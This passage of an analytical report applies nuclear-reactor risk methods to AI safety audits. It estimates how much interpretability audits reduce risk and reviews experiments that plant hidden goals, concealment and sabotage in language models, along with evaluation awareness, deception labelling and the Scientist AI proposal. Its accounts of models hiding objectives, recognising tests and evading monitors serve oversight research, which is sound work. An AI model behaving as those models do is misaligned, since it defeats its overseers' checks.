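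The benefits in the table are not quite upper limits, because the engineers left out damage to property, the loss of land and the cost of replacement power. They described this as conservative, but it lowers the estimated benefits, while the assumption of perfect performance raises them. In the Nuclear Energy Institute's later example, off-site economic losses were larger than the cost of off-site radiation doses, and a person-rem was valued at twice as much as in the engineers' analysis. Corrections of that size would raise the benefit of the seal cooling to about $26,000, still only about a quarter of its cost. It would pass only if the analyst also applied an uncertainty factor of about 4, near the top of the NRC's range. The conclusion that the seal cooling is not worth its cost is therefore fairly secure, but a bounding estimate is an upper limit only for the kinds of harm that the analyst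 counted.

A licence-renewal review by the NRC (2001) shows the same method at an existing plant. The analysts used nineteen model runs to assess fifty candidates. For nine of them, including underground power lines and a gas turbine generator, they set the frequency of losing off-site power to zero. For seven others they set the frequency of a ruptured steam generator tube to zero, and for four battery improvements they assumed that the batteries worked perfectly for 24 hours. Only one candidate passed, an instruction to emphasise to operators that they should switch promptly to recirculating the cooling water. An automatic switch was assessed with the same model run, which set the operators' failure probability to zero, but it failed. Both candidates had the same ceiling, so the difference was presumably the cost of the equipment.

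Beaver Valley Power Station's *Beaver Valley Unit 1 SAMA Analysis* valued eliminating all core damage risk at $5,120,856 over twenty years, more than a hundred times the figure implied for System 80+. The analysts first compared a generous estimate of each candidate's benefit with a cost estimate from a panel of plant staff. They refined the model to remove the generous assumptions only when the benefit was larger. Five candidates remained from a list numbered up to at least 189. They were stronger walls around the emergency batteries, earthquake-resistant battery racks, fire barriers between ventilation fans, a procedure and a mechanical device for dealing with a stuck valve, and diesel-backed power for pumps that can refill an important water tank. The operators planned to achieve the last of these with portable pumps by the end of 2007, and the summary gives no date for the other four.

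In 1996 the NRC predicted that analyses like these would not find major design changes that were worth their cost. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Model SLR New and Significant Assessment Approach for SAMA* (2019), written for plants seeking a second licence extension, experience has confirmed this. The institute had petitioned to have the requirement dropped, but it cites the NRC's own assessment. Travers mentions that reviews of two plants, Calvert Cliffs and Arkansas Nuclear One, identified several cost-beneficial enhancements. The two accounts are compatible because the candidates that pass tend to be new procedures and small pieces of hardware.

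The reactor record is weak evidence about large additions to the safeguards on AI systems, because reactors already had several layers of protection when analysts studied them. The more harm a system's existing safeguards prevent, the less a new one can save.

### A formula for the saving

The same reasoning gives a short formula. Let $R$ be the present risk and $f$ the share intercepted, the fraction of that risk in chains of events that the new safeguard could stop. Let $q$ be its miss probability, the chance that it fails to stop such a chain, given that the earlier safeguards have failed. The safeguard leaves the other chains alone, and they contribute $(1-f)R$ as before. The chains it covers contributed $fR$, and now only a fraction $q$ of them get through. The new risk $R'$ and the saving are therefore

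$$R' = (1-f)R + q f R$$

$$R - R' = f R (1-q)$$

The saving is largest when $q = 0$, and $fR$ is the ceiling. When $q = 1$ the safeguard does nothing.

In the audit example, $f$ is 0.83, the FV that event A received when the analyst entered the audit as certain to miss. With the illustrative $R$ of 0.006, the ceiling is 0.005. If the audit misses three in ten of the hidden goals that fooled the tests, then $q = 0.3$ and the saving is 0.005 × 0.7 = 0.0035. The risk falls by 58 per cent, to 0.0025.

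Using a single $q$ is a simplification. If the safeguard handles some chains better than others, the analyst has to multiply each chain's risk by its own $1-q$ and add up the results. The formula also assumes that the safeguard creates no new chains. The NRC warns its analysts that a proposed change can alter the structure of a model and produce new minimal cut sets, which recalculating the old ones will not reveal.

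Once the audit is in place, it has importance scores like any other safeguard. Its FV is 0.0015/0.0025, or 0.6, and its RAW is 0.006/0.0025, or 2.4. In general,

$$FV = \frac{fq}{1 - f(1-q)} \qquad RAW = \frac{1}{1 - f(1-q)}$$

With the same illustrative numbers, a perfect audit would have an FV of 0 and a RAW of 6. Ranking the installed safeguards by FV would put the perfect audit last, because no risk gets past it.

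The Nuclear Energy Institute uses this behaviour to decide which candidates matter. It considers a system that would halve the risk if it never failed. With a failure probability of 0.005, that system has an FV of about 0.005, and its RAW approaches 2 as it becomes more reliable. Because 2 is the usual cut-off for RAW, the institute treats a new candidate as potentially significant only if it would cut the maximum benefit by at least half. The illustrative audit would meet that standard if $q$ were 0.4 or less.

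When a safeguard has no track record, the right value of $q$ depends on the decision being made. The NRC advises against crediting systems for which reliability data are unavailable, which means setting $q$ to 1 in the formula. A manager deciding whether to release an AI system should do the same, because relying on an unproven audit could let a dangerous system out. A manager deciding whether to fund research on audits should start from the bounding estimate, which sets $q$ to 0, because setting it to 1 would value every new safeguard at zero before anyone had tried to build it.

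### Audits that miss what the tests miss

The formula's estimate is only as accurate as its value for $q$, and the easiest mistake is to set $q$ to the audit's average miss rate instead of its miss rate on hidden goals that the tests have already missed.

In the illustrative model, the tests miss 50 of every 100 systems with hidden goals. Suppose the audit, tried on all 100, misses 35 of the 50 that the tests missed and 5 of the 50 that they caught. Its average miss rate is 0.4, and using that figure would give a saving of 0.003. The right $q$ is instead its miss rate on the systems the tests missed, which is 35/50, or 0.7. The saving is therefore 0.0015, half as much, and the risk falls by 25 per cent, to 0.0045.

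An audit might miss the same problems as the tests. A system that behaves well during tests because it recognises them might also recognise an audit that runs it on sample tasks, and researchers might have tuned both methods on the same practice systems. An audit that examined the system in an unrelated way could instead miss mostly problems the tests had already caught.

An analyst who doesn't know the overlap can still set limits on the saving. An audit with an average miss rate of 0.3 misses thirty of the hundred hidden goals. At best, the tests caught all thirty, so $q$ is 0 and the saving reaches the ceiling of 0.005. At worst, all thirty are among the fifty that the tests missed, so $q$ is 0.6 and the saving is 0.002. The average rate alone therefore leaves the saving uncertain by a factor of 2.5, and better tests increase that factor. If the tests missed only thirty hidden goals, the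 audit could miss the same thirty and save nothing.

Overlap with a later safeguard matters too. The illustrative D of 0.2 is an average over all systems whose hidden goals get past the tests. Suppose the audit has a $q$ of 0.3, but the systems it misses are also the best at evading the monitors, which miss their harmful acts 40 per cent of the time. The systems it catches would have got past the monitors only about 11 per cent of the time, which keeps the average at 0.2. The hidden-goal route then contributes

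$$0.10 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.003$$

and the audit saves 0.002 instead of 0.0035. It removes seven in ten of the dangerous systems, but only four in ten of the harms, because the systems it removes are the ones that the monitors would mostly have caught anyway. To get the right answer from the formula, the analyst has to define $q$ as the share of would-be harms that the audit misses, which here is 0.6.

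A research group that wants credit for its audit should measure it on systems that have already passed behavioural tests, preferably ones that are hard for monitors to catch. Experiments with deliberately planted goals, which the next section covers, come closest to such a measurement.

### Harms and costs outside the estimate

A bounding estimate counts only the harm that a safeguard prevents, but a safeguard can also cause harm. The Nuclear Energy Institute says that nuclear analyses may leave out extra radiation doses to workers from new procedures and changes in the cost of operating and maintaining the plant.

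Operators may watch a system less closely once it has passed the audit. In the illustrative model, if this raises D, the share of harmful acts that monitoring misses, from 0.2 to 0.3, then with $q = 0.3$ the risk is 0.00375 and the saving falls from 0.0035 to 0.00225. Some of the loss comes from ordinary errors, which the audit does not address. If D rose to 0.48, the deployment would be no safer than it was without the audit. With a weaker audit, at $q = 0.7$, a rise in D to 0.27 is enough to wipe out the saving. So an audit is most likely to do net harm when it is mediocre but people trust it as if it were good.

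An audit might also create a new route to harm. For example, if outside auditors need a copy of the system, somebody could steal that copy. A theft that caused serious harm would bypass the company's monitors and response team, so it would be a separate cut set. If its probability were one in a thousand, it would cancel more than a quarter of the 0.0035.

False alarms do not directly change the probability of harm, but they use up time and cause useful systems to be discarded. In a thousand illustrative deployments, 950 systems reach the audit, of which 50 have hidden goals and 900 do not (assuming that the tests never flag a harmless system). An audit with a $q$ of 0.3 catches 35 of the 50. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless systems, it raises 45 false alarms, which is more than half of all its alarms. A company that got used to this might start to overrule the audit, which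 would raise the effective $q$.

The institute's list of costs for a reactor includes procurement, installation, maintenance, surveillance, calibration and training. An audit would need research, skilled staff and computing, and it would delay each release. Most of the research cost arises once, but the other costs recur at every deployment, so the total depends on the number of deployments.

### Ruling out and ranking

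A ceiling can rule out a project once the harm has a price. Suppose, for illustration, that the serious harm in the example would cost $100 million, the research would cost $20 million, and each audit would cost $200,000 to run. A perfect audit would save 0.005 × $100 million, or $500,000, per deployment, which leaves $300,000 after the running cost. The research would therefore pay for itself after 67 deployments. A manager who expected only 50 deployments could reject the project without estimating $q$.

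A manager who expected several hundred deployments could not decide from the ceiling alone. With $q = 0.3$, the audit would save $350,000 per deployment and pay for itself after 134 deployments. With $q = 0.7$, it would save $150,000, which is less than it costs to run, so it would never pay for itself. These figures also assume that the research succeeds and that the audit does nothing about dangers outside the model. If it did catch some of those, its value could exceed the ceiling.

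Ranking safeguards is harder, because a ceiling, like the FV it comes from, is the same for every safeguard aimed at the same chains. The nine candidates for loss of off-site power in the NRC table ranged from burying power lines to emphasising recovery steps in training, but all nine were evaluated with the same model run.

Even when two projects have different targets, the one with the higher ceiling may save less. In the illustrative model, a project to prevent ordinary errors has a ceiling of 0.001, a fifth of the audit's. If it stopped 90 per cent of those errors, it would save 0.0009, while an audit with a $q$ of 0.9 would save only 0.0005.

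The manager can be sure which project saves more only when the lowest credible saving from one exceeds the ceiling of the other. The audit beats any error-prevention project if it catches more than one in five of the hidden goals that fooled the tests, since 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001. Showing this is much easier than finding the exact value of $q$, and it is a useful target for an early experiment. The comparison requires a credible lower limit, which could be below zero because a safeguard can cause harm.

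Ceilings also overlap. The reductions that Combustion Engineering calculated for its eleven additions add up to more than 270 per cent, because several of them would prevent the same accidents. The containment spray and the filtered vent alone add up to 175 per cent. Tests and audits overlap in the same way in the illustrative model. If the manager first pays for better tests that halve the risk from the hidden-goal route, the audit's ceiling also halves, to 0.0025. At a $q$ of 0.3 the audit would then save 0.00175, half as much as before. Its $q$ might also rise, since the hidden goals that got past better tests would probably be harder to find. A ranking of projects by ceiling is therefore valid only for the first purchase, and the manager has to recalculate it after each one.

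## Interpretability audits as a new safeguard

In the illustrative model, the audit saves 0.0035 per deployment because its miss probability $q$ is 0.3, a figure that nobody measured. To measure a miss probability, researchers have to give auditors systems with known hidden goals and count how many they miss. Several groups have run such experiments since 2025. The auditors' success rates ranged from 13 to 100 per cent, depending on the auditor, the tools, and how the system acquired the goal.

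### When a bad finding stops the release

An audit prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Let $s$ be the probability that a bad finding stops the deployment. The saving is then

$$fR(1-q)s$$

With the illustrative numbers, a company that always stops a release when the audit finds a hidden goal reduces risk by 0.0035. A company that stops half the time reduces it by 0.00175, the same as if it always stopped but used a much worse audit that missed 65 per cent of hidden goals. A company that files the finding and releases the system anyway does not reduce risk.

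The kind of evidence an audit finds probably affects $s$. Two commenters on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, disagreed about whether evidence from inside an AI would persuade people. One doubted that anybody could convince others that an AI was deceptive without evidence from its behaviour. The other thought that signs of complex bioengineering concepts inside a system writing a cake recipe would be a persuasive warning. A finding that stark probably would persuade people, but a company about to lose a product will look hard for an innocent explanation of anything less. It will have a reason to do so, because at the illustrative false-alarm rate of 5 per cent most flagged systems are harmless.

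### How far a clean audit should change beliefs

An audit is also a measurement, and it can change what people believe even if it blocks nothing. Suppose the manager runs the audit by itself on a system that has a one in ten chance of a hidden goal. The audit misses three in ten hidden goals and raises no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.3}{0.10 \times 0.3 + 0.90} \approx 0.03$$

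For a system that has passed the illustrative behavioural tests, the chance is 50 in 950 (0.053) before the audit and 15 in 915 (0.016) after a clean one.

The audit has changed the manager's belief, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on what the manager would have done without it. If the company would have deployed the system anyway, a clean audit changes nothing, and all the benefit comes from the systems the audit stops. If the company holds back every unaudited system, the audit allows some to be deployed. In a thousand illustrative deployments, this leads to between two and three harms that would not otherwise have happened. The useful work those systems do may justify the harms, but in this case the audit reduces safety.

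A run of clean audits should also slowly lower the estimate of M, the general chance that a system has a hidden goal. If one system in ten has a hidden goal and the audit misses three in ten of those, it should flag 7 per cent of systems. Rejecting that one-in-ten rate with 95 per cent confidence would then take 42 clean audits in a row, or 99 if the audit misses seven in ten ($q = 0.7$). These counts assume that the systems are unrelated, which successive versions of one product are not.

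### How many planted goals a test needs

Someone who wants to claim that the miss rate $q$ is below some value $q_0$ can plant goals in $n$ systems and see whether the audit catches them all. If $q$ were equal to $q_0$, the chance of no misses would be $(1-q_0)^n$. If the audit catches every goal and that chance is 0.05 or less, the claim holds with 95 per cent confidence. For $q_0 = 0.3$, this takes nine systems, because $0.7^8 = 0.058$ and $0.7^9 = 0.040$.

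| Claim | Cases needed with no miss | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ below 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| $q$ below 0.3 | 9 | 14 |
| $q$ below 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| $q$ below 0.05 | 59 | 93 |

These are minimum sizes, and they allow no misses, so a good audit can easily fail. An audit with a true miss rate of 0.15, half the rate in the second row, would catch nine out of nine only 23 per cent of the time. A research group that believed in its method would do better with a bigger test that allows some misses, provided that it fixed the number allowed in advance. With 30 cases and up to four misses allowed, an audit with a true $q$ of 0.1 would pass 82 per cent of the time, and one with a true $q$ of 0.3 would pass only 3 per cent of the time.

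The relevant cases are those that earlier safeguards missed. In the illustrative model, the behavioural tests miss half of hidden goals, so researchers would need to plant about 18 goals to get nine usable cases, and about 118 to get 59.

### Searching for planted goals

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) established the format for these audits. One group at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the process that rewarded it and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. For estimating $q$, however, the experiment is a single case, because it samples four teams of auditors but only one hidden objective.

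Human teams are also poorly suited to repeated measurement, because a team that has played the game once knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced them with AI agents. An investigator agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13 per cent of runs, and it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. If runs failed independently, just four of them would find the objective at least once 43 per cent of the time, so either the agents tended to fail together or the pooling lost some correct answers. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to solving the game.

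A different agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the transcripts. Its three misses give an estimate of 0.3 for $q$, but with only ten behaviours tested, the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.61.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) supplied many more cases in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or deferring to users even when the users are wrong. They planted each behaviour by training some versions on conversations that displayed it and others on invented documents that described it. The resulting models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two further kinds of training to stop them. An AI agent then questioned each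 model and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the system. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI to write varied pieces of raw text for the system to continue, outside the usual conversation format. The tool is black-box, meaning that it works only through the system's inputs and outputs.

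White-box tools, which read or alter the system's internal activity, did less well. The five tested included a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into features that people can interpret, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe the activity in words. On the group of systems easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On systems with the stronger training against disclosure, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

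The detailed results are mixed on how much interpretability tools add. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. The agent exposed it in one run out of 16 with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder added, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another system gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped with that one. The agent caught it in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how the behaviour had been planted, by having the system write the user's side of the conversation. The system wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which exposed the behaviour.

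Having a useful tool was often not enough. In two thirds of runs, agents offered plain text completion never used it. Steering a system's internal activity towards honesty misled other agents by making the system admit to faults it did not have, and success fell to 22.3 per cent. A miss probability therefore depends on the whole procedure, including the auditor and the instructions, so a developer cannot carry over a figure for "sparse autoencoders" from one audit to another.

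### From success rates to a miss probability

Taken at face value, these results give the best tool a $q$ of 0.42 and the average tool on the hardest systems a $q$ of 0.78. In the illustrative model, the savings would be 0.0029 and 0.0011. Ten guesses per run is generous, though, and a success rate doesn't measure how often the same agent would flag a harmless system. On the other hand, an audit only needs to establish that something is badly wrong to stop a release, and that may be easier than identifying the problem.

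The biggest gap is that neither figure is conditional on the behavioural tests having failed. If chat alone stands in for those tests, the previous section's limits on overlap apply. Chat misses 64.5 per cent of cases, and the best tool catches 58.0 per cent. At worst, the tool catches everything that chat catches plus another 22.5 points, or 35 per cent of what chat misses. At best, it catches only cases that chat misses, which would be 90 per cent of those cases. So $q$ lies between 0.10 and 0.65. The same calculation for white-box tools on the easiest systems gives $q$ between 0.22 and 0.89 and an illustrative saving between 0.0006 and 0.0039. The agents with tools could also chat, so the overlap was probably large and the true values are probably nearer the pessimistic end.

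Sheshadri and colleagues also tried Petri, an agent that carries on long conversations with a system from a list of starting instructions. Its overall success rate was 30.9 per cent, slightly below that of plain chat, but the two methods did well on different behaviours. Petri exposed deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 for chat, and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, against 60 for chat. Each method alone succeeded in about 60 per cent of runs on these two behaviours, and a company that used both would have succeeded in at least 79 per cent. An auditing method that does worse than the existing tests can therefore still be worth adding if it fails in different cases.

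Even 56 systems are a small sample. An audit that caught all of them would show that $q$ is below 0.052, which is not quite enough to support the 0.05 in the table. The 56 systems also share 14 behaviours, and if only the behaviours count as independent cases, catching all 56 would show only that $q$ is below 0.19.

### Goals that nobody planted

Confidence limits like these apply to hidden goals of the kind the researchers planted. People worry about goals that would arise by accident in ordinary training, and nobody has a collection of those to test on.

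Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that emerge by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues planted theirs with a short course of narrow training, and they cite Minder and colleagues' finding that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a system's internal representations. A goal that emerged over the whole of training might be more diffuse. The training data can also expose a planted goal. The text-completion tool did best on systems that had learned their behaviour from documents, and the system that favoured Anthropic researchers reproduced its training conversations. A goal that arose by itself would have no such dataset. Capable systems may also recognise an audit. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release.

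A goal that arose by accident might instead be easier to detect than the behaviours in *AuditBench*. The systems in that paper were trained not to disclose their behaviour, whereas an accidental goal might come with no skill at concealment. Before that training, asking the systems about their behaviour was often enough to reveal it.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let $w$ be the share of naturally arising goals that resemble the planted ones, $q_p$ the miss rate on planted goals and $q_u$ the miss rate on goals that are unlike them. Then

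$$q = w\,q_p + (1-w)\,q_u$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $w$ is 0.6 and that the audit might miss every unfamiliar goal, so $q_u$ is 1. Nine catches in nine planted cases would then put $q$ at 0.58 or less. Fifty-nine catches in 59 would lower that bound only to 0.43, and no number of further cases could lower it below 0.4. After the first dozen or so cases, a research group would learn more by varying how it plants the goals than by adding more of the same kind. *AuditBench* supports this, since the average success rate fell from 51.3 per cent to 22.2 per cent when only the training method changed.

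### Deciding what counts as a hidden goal

To count misses, researchers also need to know which cases are real. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has the necessary examples of strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. They see three obstacles to labelling a case with confidence.

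The most basic difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without intending to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may understand what its owner will believe, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a system for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The system learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this or picked up a habit. To tell which, an experimenter has to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as a plan would.

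Role-play is another obstacle, because many tests put a system in a story that invites it to lie. In one, the system plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked the same system who would be most likely to write such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers. It is therefore hard to tell whether the false assurance was an attempt to deceive or part of the role-play.

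Finally, a prompt can change what a system believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. This did not happen when the prompt told it to pretend. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its false claim was an honest mistake.

Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer, so the obvious remedy is to label a case as deceptive when that reasoning includes an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept that such labels are sound for current systems. But this method labels every unwritten deception as honest, and a detector validated on it may have learned only to recognise talk of deceiving. Searching for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent raises the same questions about what the system believes.

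Wrong labels quickly shrink the usable sample. If an audit catches nine planted deceptions out of nine, and four of them later turn out to be role-play, the other five support only the claim that $q$ is below 0.45. *AuditBench* largely avoids this problem because it defines its behaviours by what the system does, such as flattering users or inventing citations. But most of these behaviours are not deceptive strategies, so the easiest cases to label are the least like the danger in the illustrative model.

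### Amodei, Nanda and the meaning of reliable

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is the best-known case for treating interpretability as a dependable test. Amodei wants something like a brain scan for AI, with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", including deception and power-seeking. He would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, but worried that this would be too late, since AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

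He argues that outward behaviour is a poor guide to deceit, and compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Training can also teach a system to look aligned without being so. Interpretability should therefore serve as an independent check, like the held-out examples that machine-learning researchers use to test a system on material it has not trained on. He warns that the check loses its value if developers train against its results, and loses some of it even if they consult it too often during one production run.

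This warning affects $q$ directly, because a company with a bad finding may well retrain the system and audit it again instead of cancelling. In the illustrative model, the audit misses 15 of the 50 hidden goals that got past the tests and flags the other 35. If retraining removes 25 of those 35 goals and teaches the remaining ten systems to hide theirs from the audit, then 25 of the 50 reach the public, the effective $q$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the saving falls from 0.0035 to 0.0025.

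Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he gave up this view in his 2025 post. He thinks that critics of behavioural testing apply a standard that interpretability would also fail. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap, and the best tools for separating them make errors. Showing that a system contains no deception is even harder, because an auditor could always have missed it. Nanda tentatively defined "highly reliable" as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. An audit would have to catch 2,995 planted cases in a row to show that it met this standard by itself.

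Several replies proposed ways round this. One commenter argued that if people understood 99.9 per cent of a system, they could run only that part. Another answered that no explanation so far accounts for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a system that it covers, and Nanda doubted that the plan was feasible. A different reply held that an audit need only show whether deception was high and rising or low and falling from one generation of systems to the next, without finding every deceptive mechanism. Such an audit could be much less sensitive, but this assumes that the signal tracks the real level of deception even in systems that are getting better at hiding it. Asked about simple detectors that had scored 95 to 99 per cent, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if such detectors exceeded 99 per cent on unfamiliar material in new generations of systems.

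Nanda later added a note that his post had begun as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable path, and that on closer reading Amodei had not said this. Their remaining disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. Detecting "most" problems literally means a $q$ below 0.5, which nothing in Nanda's argument rules out. He expects interpretability to add a signal whose errors differ from those of other methods, which is also the core of Amodei's case. An audit with a $q$ of 0.3 falls far short of the 99.9 per cent standard but still cuts the illustrative risk by 58 per cent. The two mainly disagree about whether a clean scan could ever justify a release that other evidence did not support, and on present results it could not. *AuditBench* also tests the more modest claim that white-box methods catch what behavioural ones miss. It reports a few individual successes,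 but the average effect turns negative on the harder systems.

Since then the two have moved in different directions. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means working on problems that bear directly on safety and measuring progress on concrete tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, the tendency of a system to notice that it is being tested, where simple activation steering, which pushes a system's internal activity in a chosen direction, worked better than more complex methods. A critic replied in *The pragmatic interpretability trap* that such research takes on the extra work of looking inside a system while competing with black-box methods that do not, so the methods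 that survive are those that beat the baseline, whether or not anybody understood more. An analyst estimating $q$ for next year's audit needs that comparison with the baseline. The criticism applies more strongly to research that might become useful much later. Anthropic now uses interpretability in audits of new models before release, looking for deception, scheming and different behaviour under evaluation.

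### Audits in system cards and risk reports

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model and the tests it went through. Anthropic's 2025 card for its Claude 4 models included findings from the agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations. The company's pilot report on sabotage risk uses such audits as part of its evidence that current Claude models are unlikely to undermine the company's safety work. How strongly an audit that found little supports the conclusion that the risk is low depends on $q$.

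*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested how reliable those audits are. The team trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs without being told which models they were. He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97 per cent and wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment". A real company's $s$ would depend on whether he succeeded in blocking it.

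Working alone, the automated agent exposed one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts were almost always correct, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The benign models misbehaved more than the company's released models do, and Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded by itself if the baseline had been a released model.

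The automated audit scores models on kinds of behaviour, such as unprompted sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues caution that these scores allow comparisons between models but mean nothing in absolute terms, because they depend on the mix of prompts. They therefore cannot be used as the miss probability $q$, but the blind test gives a bound on it. With 95 per cent confidence, three catches out of three put $q$ below 0.63, and two benign models cleared out of two put the false-alarm rate only below 0.78.

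This figure also belongs to a different event in the illustrative model. Bowman and the agent examined the systems' behaviour and written reasoning without tools that read internal activity, so their audit is a thorough version of the behavioural tests, and its miss rate is evidence about T. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and their sabotage spread to coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made it easier to notice. The steering that Nanda cites also mainly affects T, since its purpose is to make behavioural tests harder to recognise. Estimating a separate $q$ for an audit of internals would require running the same blind test on systems that Bowman's audit had already missed. Nine such systems would be enough to support the illustrative 0.3 if the auditors caught them all.

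## Non-agentic AI as a change of design

An interpretability audit can catch hidden goals, but it does not make them less common. Other researchers hope to build capable systems that have no goals to hide, which would remove M and T from the illustrative tree instead of adding an event after them. Chemical engineers have made the same distinction for almost fifty years.

### The tank at Bhopal

In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He suggested that engineers eliminate hazards where they could, instead of relying on safety systems and procedures (American Institute of Chemical Engineers [AIChE], 2012). He was challenging the habit of storing large quantities of flammable or toxic material at manufacturing plants, according to the National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer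 CropScience* (2012). Engineers now call his approach inherently safer design.

The standard example is the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate in 1984 killed at least 3,000 people and left more than 100,000 with permanent health effects, according to NSPE, the American society of professional engineers. The chemical was an intermediate that the plant made in one step and consumed in a later one. Storing it was convenient but unnecessary, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*. If the plant had used it as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. Within a year of the disaster, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of similar chemicals.

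Suppose a risk model includes a disaster that requires a full tank, a leak, and a failure of the equipment that should contain the gas. A second set of containment equipment adds an event to this cut set and multiplies the risk by the probability that the new equipment fails, and somebody has to keep it working for as long as the tank is full. Removing the tank eliminates the cut set, but it also changes how the rest of the plant can fail. Pipes can still leak, though far less, and two steps that the tank used to separate now have to run in time with each other, so trouble in one may spread to the other. The analyst therefore has to draw a new fault tree and compare its total risk with that of the old one.

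### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads the best-known attempt to remove the hazard from AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts from three properties that make an agent dangerous in combination: intelligence, the ability to acquire and use knowledge; affordances, the actions open to the system; and goal-directedness, a preference for some states of the world over others. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to report accurate probabilities is not, but it would become goal-directed if its designers made it count one category double.

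They think removing any one of the three properties would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence and removes the goals. As a second precaution, it has very few affordances, because it can only answer questions with probabilities.

It has two parts. The **world model** generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a weight. For a theory $\theta$ that takes $\ell(\theta)$ bits to write down,

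$$P(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto 2^{-\ell(\theta)} \times P(\text{data} \mid \theta)$$

A theory therefore gets more weight if it is short and if it makes the observed data likely. Each extra bit of length halves the weight. The **inference machine** answers questions. To find the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$, it averages over all the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, \text{data}) = \sum_{\theta} P(Y \mid X, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \text{data})$$

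The averaging matters for safety. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one gives a 0.9 probability that an action will cause harm and the other gives 0.1. Ordinary training may settle on either theory, and a system that settled on the second would be wrongly confident that the action is safe. The average is 0.5, which is high enough for any sensible operator to block the action.

There are too many theories to compute that sum exactly. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate it, using examples that the world model generates. They compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page although strong play requires a large network. Because the world model can generate unlimited examples, more computing power should bring the network's answers closer to the one correct probability. They contrast this with current systems, which some evidence suggests become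 more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

A language model learns to imitate its training data, which include lies, boasts, mistakes and text by people who are scheming. The Scientist AI is meant to treat the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" as evidence that somebody wrote it, and to estimate separately whether it is true.

### Why its designers expect no goals

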